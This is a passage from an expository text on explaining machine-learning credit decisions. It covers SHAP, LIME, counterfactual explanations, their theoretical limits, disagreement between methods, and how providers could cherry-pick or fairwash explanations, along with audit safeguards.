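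There are two main ways to fill in a missing value. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over cases that share the known values, so a missing postcode would come only from other people with low incomes. To make the calculation easier, they also allow an approximation that treats inputs as independent and draws postcodes from everybody, as in the example above.

The difference matters when inputs are correlated. In a reference dataset of ten people, Northside has four low earners and one high earner, while Southside has one low earner and four high earners. A model that uses only postcode gives 0.10 to everyone in Northside and 0.70 to everyone in Southside, so its average output is 0.40. If SHAP draws postcodes only from low earners, the average output given her low income is 0.22, and income gets an attribution of −0.09 even though the model never uses it. If SHAP draws from everybody,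 income correctly gets zero, but some of the resulting combinations may not exist in real life.

Exact calculation becomes impractical because the number of sets doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer Kernel SHAP, which estimates the attributions by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. LIME gives most weight to the copies nearest the applicant, whereas Kernel SHAP gives most weight to copies that take almost all or almost none of their inputs from the applicant. With LIME's usual weights, the results do not generally satisfy Lundberg and Lee's conditions, which is one reason the two methods can explain the same decision differently.

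### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants a loan may care less about how her score breaks down than about what would change it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her about the nearest application that would have succeeded, for example one with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. They find it by searching for the altered application x′ that minimises

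λ × (b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

y′ is the output she wants, so the first term is large when x′ misses the target. d is the distance between her real application and the altered one. λ sets the importance of hitting the target relative to staying close, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its area, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

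What counts as nearby depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much an input typically varies, as the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose the applicant could get the loan by earning £4,000 more or by owing £2,000 less. In pounds, the change in debt is nearer. But if the MAD is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 0.5 and 1, so the change in income is nearer. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

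Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. These are the results for one white student whose predicted grades were below average:

| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT score |
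|---|---|---|
| The student's real values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, not scaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

US GPAs normally stop at 4, so the unscaled search's result is impossible. For another student, it returned a GPA of −1.6. The searches also treated race as a number that could take any value and returned values such as 0.3, until Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the two codes in the data.

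After that correction, the search changed the race of both black students in the sample to white, whichever distance measure it used. This shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

Counterfactuals have an advantage over LIME and SHAP because the provider can check each one exactly by running the decision model on the altered application. No second model is involved, so there is no approximation error. However, each counterfactual covers only one alternative. Suppose the lender whose model appears in the four-person table approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.50. The low-income applicant from Northside would then get the loan if she had a high income, or if she lived in Southside.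 A letter that mentioned only income would be true but would omit the role of her postcode. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals.

A counterfactual can also be true of the model but useless as advice. The search treats inputs as independent, but an applicant may need a new job to raise her income, which would shorten her time with her current employer and might lower her score. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that an accurate account of how the inputs affect one another would be extremely hard to build and explain, and that people can use counterfactuals to spot errors in their data without one. Their argument is convincing for spotting errors but less so for planning, because an applicant who follows the advice will change more than one input.

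### Querying the model about people who do not exist

All three methods rely on altered cases, and many of these, like the cases TREPAN generates, resemble no real person. If SHAP combines a 22-year-old applicant's age with a reference person's 30 years of employment, the model has to score someone who cannot exist. That score may be arbitrary, but SHAP includes it in the average like any other.

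Counterfactual searches have a related problem because they look for the smallest change that alters the output. Wachter and colleagues note that in image recognition, this often produces a change that people can barely see but that gives the image a completely different label. The altered image seems to lie slightly outside the range of real images. They say researchers need to learn more about how to describe that range before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images. For tabular data, they suggest keeping each input within the range found in the training data. This rules out a GPA of −1.6, but not the 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, because each of those values is common on its own.

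The damage these queries do seems to depend on the type of model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, studied partial dependence, which sets one input to the same value for everyone in the data, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. SHAP combines values in the same way when it borrows them from everyone in the data. On artificial data whose inputs had a correlation of 0.85, they added up the curves and checked how well the total reproduced each model's outputs. R² was 0.885 and 0.905 for two models made of decision trees, but only 0.541 and 0.623 for a neural network and a support vector machine, both of which produce smooth functions.

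Selbæk and Hammer suggest that unrealistic queries explain the difference. A tree-based model can only return values within the range it learned from real cases, while a smooth function may go far outside it. They did not test this explanation directly. The problem also looked much less serious at lower correlations. Rescaling the curves to correct for the distortions improved R² by only 1% to 2% at a correlation of 0.3, compared with 59% for the neural network at 0.85.

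Small changes to a case can also change its explanation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, added small random noise to 30 test cases from a data set on malnutrition in Madagascar and compared the explanations before and after. On their scale, 1 means no change. LIME scored 0.70 on a random forest, 0.66 on XGBoost, another tree-based model, and 0.74 on a neural network. SHAP scored 0.90, 0.98 and 0.69, respectively.

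The data set has only 253 records, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. An explanation can also be stable without containing any information. SHAP got its highest stability score with XGBoost, but for some cases in which that model was almost certain, SHAP had returned zero for every input.

### What attributions cannot show

SHAP gave the low-income applicant from Northside an attribution of −0.15 for income. In the table of four people, a high income would raise her approval probability from 0.10 to 0.50, an increase of 0.40 rather than the 0.15 she might infer from the attribution. For a low-income applicant from Southside, the same calculation gives income an attribution of −0.05, even though a high income would not change that applicant's probability, because the model gives everyone in Southside 0.70.

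The arithmetic in both cases is correct. SHAP compares an applicant with the average of the reference data, not with a changed version of her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for flexible models, one comparison may reveal nothing about the other.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the real one.

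A model whose only input is income shows why the theorem holds. SHAP attributes to income the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the reference data. If two models both give her 0.30 and both average 0.50, income receives −0.20 in each. Yet earning £1,000 more could raise her output to 0.35 in one model and lower it to 0.25 in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution, because its outputs far from her can vary to produce the required average.

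Suppose an applicant uses some rule to decide, from the attribution alone, whether raising her income would raise or lower her score. The rule has one success rate for models where the answer is "raise" and another for models where it is "lower". Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%, and always answering "raise" gives 100% and 0%. By the theorem, if a rule has to work for every model in a flexible family, its two guaranteed success rates cannot add up to more than 100%, so it offers no better guarantee than guessing.

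The theorem requires some of the reference data to lie outside the neighbourhood the applicant is asking about, which is almost always true. It also requires a family of models flexible enough to behave differently there. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions can fail outside the worst case that the theorem covers, which matters because the models lenders train may not be worst cases. They show that when a curve is picked at random from a family too simple for the theorem to apply, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and checked whether attributions predicted the effect of moving one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated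 Gradients did little better than random guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The experiments make the objection hard to defend for neural networks, but they provide less evidence about tree-based models, which are also common for tabular data. Despite the theorem, the attribution "compared with the average applicant, your income accounts for −0.15 of your score" remains true by definition. It becomes misleading when the lender presents it as advice, or when the applicant naturally reads it that way.

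Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about it repeatedly. To find out whether more income would help a loan applicant, one can rerun the model with a higher income. The lender can do this in seconds, but the applicant generally can't, so she depends on the lender to ask the right question.

Other theoretical results, including the one on shallow decision trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, also tie the success of local explanations to simplicity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions fail even for some extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the applicant from Northside, a single score for "low income in Northside" would be clearer than separate scores of −0.15 and −0.25, since a low income counts against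 people only there. But the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of inputs, and someone would have to decide which to report.

### Turning explanations back into predictions

If explanations of a model contain real information about it, they should make its outputs predictable, and Selbæk and Hammer tested whether they do. For SHAP, they calculated attributions for many training cases, sorted the cases into 20 groups by the value of one input, and averaged that input's attributions in each group. They joined the averages into a curve and repeated this for every input. To score a new case, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up. They fitted nothing to the model's outputs except the overall level, so a good result had to come from the explanations.

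The experiments used 13 real data sets and four types of black box. Eight of the data sets have two classes and cover subjects such as breast cancer, heart disease, spam and wine quality. The figures below are averages for predicting the true class. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | AUC |
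|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Predictor built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model is interpretable because it has one curve per input and adds up the values read from those curves. Selbæk and Hammer argue that the results favour keeping the black box and explaining it, because it is the most accurate predictor and its SHAP curves show almost as much as the additive model's curves would. An organisation that switched to the additive model would lose 0.017 of AUC and gain curves that are only slightly more informative.

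This is good evidence that SHAP attributions contain a lot of information, and it is compatible with the impossibility theorem. In the example with one input, a single attribution of −0.20 cannot show whether more income would help, but plotting the attributions of applicants at every income level would show the model's whole curve, shifted down by the average. Selbæk and Hammer's predictor likewise needs the explanations of many people, which the lender has but a refused applicant, who sees only her own, does not.

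The comparison also offers only limited support for using black boxes in lending. None of its eight data sets is about credit. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known credit data set because most of its columns had only two values, which makes their method uninformative. They also dropped a data set on which partial dependence had failed badly for one model.

More importantly, AUC measures how well a predictor anticipates real outcomes, and a predictor can do that well while disagreeing with the black box about individuals. Selbæk and Hammer also compared the SHAP predictor with the black boxes' own outputs across all 13 data sets. R² was 0.798, so the predictor missed about a fifth of the variation. Part of the shortfall comes from combinations of inputs, such as a penalty for low incomes that applies only in Northside, which a sum of separate curves cannot express. The black box may owe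 some of its extra accuracy to such combinations, which the explanations leave out. Selbæk and Hammer say that the choice between a black box and an interpretable model also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which their test does not measure.

### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

Rebuilding predictions is one of many ways to test an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to prove that tests of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Each of their three tests ranks a different explanation of the same output first. The model has four inputs and gives the case a score of 20. Deleting each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Explanation A attributes exactly these amounts to the inputs, while B and C attribute other amounts and rank the inputs differently.

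| Explanation | Two highest-ranked inputs | Error in predicting the effect of each deletion | Score with only those two inputs | Score without those two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

The first test, infidelity, measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score, and A predicts them perfectly. B does best on the test that keeps only the two highest-ranked inputs, and C does best on the test that deletes them. C does so despite ranking input 1 third, even though input 1 has by far the largest effect when deleted alone, because the inputs work in combination.

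Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these tests is simply wrong. An explanation that names two inputs could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. A list of attributions could be a prediction about what happens when each input changes, or only a ranking. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't settle which of these is meant. The researchers express eight existing tests in a common form and find that they differ in which altered cases they compare, what counts as a good result, and how they combine the results. They conclude that people should choose a test to suit the purpose of the explanation and publish their reasons.

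This account explains the three-way conflict well, but some tests are still better than others. Selbæk and Hammer checked several tests on explanations they had deliberately damaged. In one case, they shuffled each curve so that the effects kept their sizes but were matched to the wrong input values. Infidelity gave the intact explanation the better score only 34.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. They think this is because infidelity mostly depends on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Faithfulness correlation, which measures whether replacing inputs with larger attributions changes the output more, gave the intact explanation the better score 99.8% of the time.

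A lender could therefore report an excellent score on one published test for an explanation that does badly on another, and even a worthless explanation could pass some tests. An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know whether changing the inputs named in the letter would change the decision. A lender that lists attributions in the letter can check this by rerunning its model with those inputs changed before sending the letter.

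## How much choice a provider has over the explanation it gives

A refused applicant usually receives one explanation, although the lender could have sent her many other equally correct ones. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the explanation: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the decision model, and the reference data. A lender can use this freedom without tampering with anything, because its staff must make these choices before they can explain any refusal.

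### Choosing a method

Bordt and colleagues trained a tree-based model on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They explained its output for one person with LIME, DiCE and two versions of SHAP. DiCE searches for counterfactuals and can convert them into attributions. The four sets of attributions conflicted. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE gave the largest share to capital gains. The person was one of the first six in the test data, and the paper includes the charts for all six.

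In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used the term "disagreement problem" for conflicts between explanations of the same decision. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often run into the problem. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

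Nearly all the interviewees thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (inputs that appear in both top-k lists) ÷ k

If LIME's top three inputs are income, debt and postcode, and SHAP's are debt, postcode and age, agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure also requires each shared input to have the same rank.

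The researchers compared six methods on several models and data sets. For a neural network trained on seven inputs from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. But LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed on images, where they scored the same patches and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

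Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The participants had no applicant to mislead, so a lender's choice of method may often reflect habit rather than strategy. An applicant will still struggle to challenge a choice that specialists cannot justify.

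### Settings and repeated runs

Each method also has settings that can change its explanation. In the earlier example of the applicant with three credit accounts, changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood reversed the apparent effect of opening another account. Counterfactuals depend on the distance measure, and a single search program can return many of them. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. A lender can then choose which true statement to put in the letter.

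In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) show how widely counterfactual programs can differ on one refused applicant from an Australian credit data set. Two programs each changed a different single value in her record, another changed all 14 values, and one found no counterfactual. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can bring any input into the explanation by switching programs.

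They also point out that some methods involve chance, so a provider can rerun the same program until it returns a convenient explanation. This would be harder to notice than a change of method. People comparing letters might wonder why some applicants received a chart of attributions and others a counterfactual, but a rerun leaves the format of the letter unchanged.

Researchers have narrowed some of these choices. Bordt and colleagues accept that there are now principled ways to set LIME's width, and that simple tests can rule out methods whose explanations barely change when the model does. But they argue that the number of plausible methods and settings is still growing, and that nobody can show one reasonable explanation to be more correct than another.

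### The shape of the decision model

A lender can also choose between decision models that perform about equally well. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on medical records of people with diabetes. The two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP gave different attributions for a patient for whom their predictions matched.

Counterfactuals were just as sensitive to the choice of model. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked on a tree-based model also worked on a logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one input, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

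Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran a much larger comparison on 24 data sets, using four tree-based models and a logistic regression. It included only cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the two SHAP rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In 76.8%, the models differed on at least one of the top three inputs.

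Some of these differences would matter in a discrimination case. For 200 people in the census data, the explanations of one tree-based model mainly pointed to marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of the logistic regression pointed to education, sex and age. An auditor who saw only the explanations would have more reason to suspect sex discrimination in the logistic regression. Part of the gap may come from the explanation method, because Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the logistic regression. But even among the tree-based models, which were all explained with the same version, the explanations differed fairly often.

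None of this proves that the explanations were wrong, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. A lender that picks a model for its presentable explanations must also use that model to make lending decisions, which limits how freely it can choose a model.

Bordt and colleagues make the stronger argument that a lender can alter the explanations applicants receive without affecting any real decision. SHAP queries the model about people who will never apply, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. If the lender changes the model's output for such people, the explanations given to real applicants can change too.

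### Reference data

The explanation for the low-income applicant from Northside can depend heavily on the comparison group. In the earlier table of four people, the model gives her an approval probability of 0.10, the high earner in Northside 0.50 and both people in Southside 0.70.

Now suppose that the lender compares her only with people in Northside. The average output for this group is (0.10 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.30. Replacing her postcode with another group member's changes nothing, because they all live in the same district, so postcode gets 0. Income gets the whole difference, 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. The table below sets this beside the earlier result for all four people and adds two more groups:

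| Reference data | Average output | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four people | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| The two people in Northside | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| The two people with low incomes | 0.40 | 0 | −0.30 |
| The three people with a probability of at least 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.20 | −0.33 |

The applicant, the model and the formula are the same in every row. By changing the comparison group, the lender can make her refusal appear to depend only on her income, only on her postcode, or on both. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect on artificial data with two population groups. Changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

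Every row is still a correct answer to some question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets the attributions as answers to why the model gave this output rather than the average one. Her income and postcode both help explain why she scored below the average of all four people, but her postcode can't explain why she scored below the Northside average, since everyone in Northside shares it. The paper also warns that the average may not match the output for any actual case. Nobody in Northside has the average probability of 0.30, so even the correct answer doesn't compare her with a real person.

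A lender could give a respectable reason for comparing her only with her neighbours. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests that a refused borrower may be best served by an explanation that credits only the things she can change. To produce one, the provider compares her with a case that matches her on everything she cannot change. If the lender treats her address as fixed, this method produces the row in which postcode gets 0. That row is reasonable guidance for someone who wants a loan and has no plans to move, but it is useless to someone who suspects that the lender penalises her district.

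Other researchers also treat the comparison group as a deliberate choice. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing reference data to suit the question. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar point about methods of filling in missing inputs, calling each "the right answer to a different question". *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes a set of explanation programs, presents the freedom to frame the "narrative" as an advantage. For example, a lender could compare every applicant with a perfect candidate, which non-technical readers would easily understand.

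A provider cannot always change an explanation by changing the comparison group. The TrustyAI researchers explained a model of house prices using a random sample, a set of typical cases and the full training data as comparison groups, and got very similar results. Only a specially generated group gave very different ones. *RelShap* (2026) likewise argues that switching between the training data and the full data has a negligible effect when the two have similar distributions. In *Do not explain without context* (2021), explanations of a credit score were similar whether the comparison group was all customers or only those who had repaid, because the two groups largely overlapped.

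A lender that samples at random from all its applicants can therefore do little to influence the result. Most of a lender's discretion comes from picking a subgroup, so requiring a random sample of all applicants would remove much of it.

### Whether disagreement is a fault

Some researchers think the disagreement problem is partly a misunderstanding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that many supposedly conflicting methods calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on reference data a failure only when someone hides which data they used or presents the result as the only possible one. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also attributes most of the disagreement to differences in how methods measure effects rather than in their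 quality.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to differences in how they hide inputs and how they handle inputs that act together. Two inputs act together in the four-person table. Raising the applicant's income would add 0.40 to her probability, and moving her to Southside would add 0.60. Doing both would also add 0.60, which is 0.40 less than the sum of the separate effects. A method whose attributions must add up to a fixed total has to divide this overlap between the two inputs, and the model does not determine how.

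Before concluding that two methods really disagree, Sarpong and Commey propose checking that both explain the same output, use the same inputs and reference data, and treat missing inputs in the same way. The researcher should then run each method with more samples to see whether random error explains the difference.

Bordt and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that the methods measure different aspects of a model, and answer in a footnote that "this is exactly the point". The reply defends the methods by explaining how two conflicting lists can both be correct, but it helps the applicant much less. A data scientist can run several methods and compare the results, while the applicant gets one result from a method the lender chose, and often won't know what that method measures.

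It would help if providers stated the question their explanation answers. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for researchers includes the reference data, the treatment of missing inputs and the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. A lender could similarly write "compared with other applicants from your postcode". A careful reader might then realise that this comparison cannot reveal a penalty for living there, although many applicants would probably miss it.

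### What a provider could gain

Goethals and colleagues describe three broad motives for choosing an explanation strategically. In their scenarios, the explanations are all technically correct, and the provider picks the one that suits it best.

One reason for a provider to choose a particular explanation is to avoid liability. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a member of that group. The DiCE software makes this form of fairwashing easy because it lets its user list the inputs that may appear in a counterfactual. If the bank leaves sex or ethnicity off the list, no explanation will include it. A manufacturer could similarly explain a self-driving car accident by pointing to the weather or human error, drawing attention away from a design flaw.

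Providers may also choose explanations that suit their own preferences. An employer could suggest a small, practical change to applicants it likes and tell older applicants to change something they can't. The model's decisions would stay the same, but the older applicants would find it much harder to succeed next time. An organisation with a political aim could publish only the explanations of an immigration model that support stricter language requirements.

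The remaining motive is profit. A recruiter could tell a candidate that she would have got an interview if she had known Python, and advertise a Python course beside the explanation. In lending, the interest rate can depend on which counterfactual the applicant follows, so the lender could suggest the changes that would earn it the most.

These scenarios are hypothetical and show only what providers could gain. Goethals and colleagues add that a provider might select explanations for good reasons, such as to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, but they doubt that an unregulated company should have that power.

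### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Judging whether a provider has cherry-picked an explanation requires a standard for what it should have sent. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses the provider's own procedure as the standard. This procedure specifies which models and search methods the provider considers and how it ranks the counterfactuals they produce. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the provider sends it even though it does not rank first. Several counterfactuals may score equally well, so the procedure also needs a rule for breaking ties.

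In one example, a 30-year-old woman in a temporary job who earns €25,000 has been refused a loan. The provider has found five counterfactuals, which are changes to her inputs that would have led to approval. It says it chooses the one that changes the fewest inputs, and ties go to the lower-numbered counterfactual.

| Counterfactual | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
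|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | **1** | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | **1** |
| 4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Counterfactual 1 ranks first, but it suggests that the model treats men and women differently. If the provider sends counterfactual 3 instead, the applicant reads that she needs to have €1,000 more income, hold a permanent job and be a year older. This explanation is true but cherry-picked, because it ranks third under the stated criterion.

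The provider can hide this by changing the criterion afterwards. Suppose it claims to rank counterfactuals by distance. It rescales income and age so that the values in the example run from 0 to 1, and counts a change of gender or job as 1. The distance for counterfactual 3 is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, compared with √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for counterfactual 1, so counterfactual 3 now ranks first. Distance is a standard criterion and would look reasonable to an auditor. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure "omittance".

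Even the scaling affects the result. The provider divided income differences by €10,000, the range in the example. If it had divided them by €100,000, counterfactual 1 would have ranked first again.

Cherry-picking in this sense doesn't always leave the applicant with worse advice. She can act on counterfactual 3 more easily than on counterfactual 1, which would require her to be a man. But she loses evidence of possible discrimination, and she has no way of knowing that the evidence existed.

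### Detecting cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues ran experiments in which a provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that change a person's sex, relationship or marital status. They tested how well an auditor could detect this with three levels of access.

An auditor with full access gets the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated ranking criterion. For each person in the census data, the provider ran DiCE with ten seeds and chose among the results. When the provider claimed to choose the nearest counterfactual, the auditor could rerun the code on the first ten people and find some explanations that were not the nearest. Rerunning it on the same ten people showed no violations when the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes. For eight of the first 100 people, however, the provider had passed over a counterfactual with fewer changes.

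The number of changes is a weak test because it produces many ties, and the provider can often find an equally short counterfactual that avoids the sensitive inputs. A fixed rule for breaking ties would give the provider less choice. A larger audit would also be more likely to find a case. If an auditor picked ten of those 100 people at random, the chance of missing all eight cases would be about 42%, compared with about 5% for 30 people.

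An auditor has partial access when something is missing, such as the seeds or the model itself. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds for both the model and the search, and ran each version twice, once with all inputs open to change and once with the sensitive ones excluded. This gave 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average, although an auditor might expect it to do worse because it has fewer options.

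This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works. Excluding some inputs can keep it from making pointless changes. Changing the seed often affected the quality scores more than excluding inputs did, so an auditor without the seeds couldn't tell a suspicious result from ordinary variation.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor has only the explanations, perhaps because several applicants have pooled their letters or sent them to a journalist. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible if the provider could have used any model, method and criterion, because some combination of these could have produced any given letter.

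An auditor can check more when a provider makes a specific claim about its model. Suppose the provider claims to use a linear model, but its letters imply that earning more than €50,000 helps women and hurts men. A linear model that uses only income and gender cannot do this, because extra income must push everyone's score in the same direction. The letters would then contradict the claim, even though no single letter looked suspicious.

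### Fixing the choices in advance

An auditor with full access to a stated procedure can confirm that it could have produced the explanation, but cannot tell what else the provider tried before deciding which procedure to state. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's freedom beforehand instead of relying on detection afterwards. They want providers to disclose all settings and seeds, and to state any search limit as a number of steps, because a time limit gives different results on faster computers. If a method involves chance, a policy should determine the seeds, for example through a list declared in advance.

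Timing is the most important part of this safeguard. If the lender fixes its method, settings, seeds, reference data, ranking criterion and tie-breaking rule before it explains any refusal, the procedure gives exactly one explanation for each applicant. Sending an applicant a different one would break the lender's rule, and an auditor who reran the procedure would find out. The lender should also lodge the rule with a regulator or another outside body, because otherwise it could write the rule later and backdate it.

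A determined lender could still test many rules on past applicants and register the one that seldom mentions gender. Partly for this reason, Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on common specifications for each sector, such as banking. Goethals and colleagues go further, arguing that governments should set the framework and that the people affected by the decisions should have a say in it. Until then, they would require providers to fully disclose their explanation method and its settings.

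A common standard would have to state the purpose of the explanation, because a single rule can serve one purpose at the expense of another. Ranking by fewest changes would give the woman in the example counterfactual 1, which is evidence for a complaint but poor advice. Excluding gender would give her usable advice but hide that evidence. The standard could require two counterfactuals, one limited to things she can change and one free to change any input, each with its own ranking rule fixed in advance.

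## Explanations that look fairer than the decisions they describe

A surrogate describes how the provider treats everyone, so a misleading one can hide a difference between whole groups, whereas withholding an awkward counterfactual hides evidence from one applicant. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this risk in *Fairwashing*, defining it as promoting a false perception that a company's models are fair. In their typical scenario, a company that fears an audit shows the auditor a readable surrogate instead of its real model. The surrogate gives the same answer as the real model in most cases but treats the groups more equally, which satisfies the auditor.

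A lender could also give this false impression by accident. Staff who train a surrogate usually aim for high fidelity and a short rule, and neither ensures that the surrogate's approval gap matches the lender's.

### How much the approval gap can change

Suppose the lender with the 20-point approval gap publishes a surrogate with 95% fidelity, meaning it matches the lender's decisions for 190 of its 200 applicants. In the other 10 cases, the surrogate refuses five people from group A whom the lender approved and approves five from group B whom the lender refused. The lender approved 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, but the surrogate approves 55 and 45, so its approval gap is 10 points, half the real one.

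The same arithmetic gives a general limit. Call the number of cases N, the share of cases on which the two models disagree d, and the smaller group's share of all cases p. Each disagreement changes one person's outcome, which moves the approval rate of that person's group by 1 ÷ (size of the group). One person makes the most difference in the smaller group, which has p × N members. There are d × N disagreements, so together they can change the gap by at most

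(d × N) ÷ (p × N) = d ÷ p

For the lender, d is 0.05 and p is 0.5, so the limit is 10 points, which the surrogate in the example reaches. The limit is much looser when one group is small:

| Fidelity | Smaller group is half of all cases | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| 95% | 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 20 points | 40 points | 100 points |

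The earlier table of ten applicants shows how this can happen innocently, since the staff only wanted a rule with a single test. The lender approved six of the seven applicants from Southside and none of the three from Northside, a gap of 85.7 percentage points. The income surrogate made one mistake, approving applicant 10 from Northside, so its decisions showed a gap of only 52.4 points. That reduction of 33.3 points is the largest the limit allows (0.1 ÷ 0.3).

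Usually the errors partly cancel out. If the first lender's surrogate got a random 5% of each group wrong, it would approve about 59 people from group A and 41 from group B, a gap of 18 points.

A surrogate can also overstate the gap. If a surrogate has a 10-point gap and 95% fidelity, and the two groups are of equal size, an applicant can conclude only that the lender's own gap on those cases is between 0 and 20 points. She could calculate the lender's gap directly from a list of its decisions and each person's group, so a falsely small gap can mislead only people who don't have that list.

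### What the experiments found

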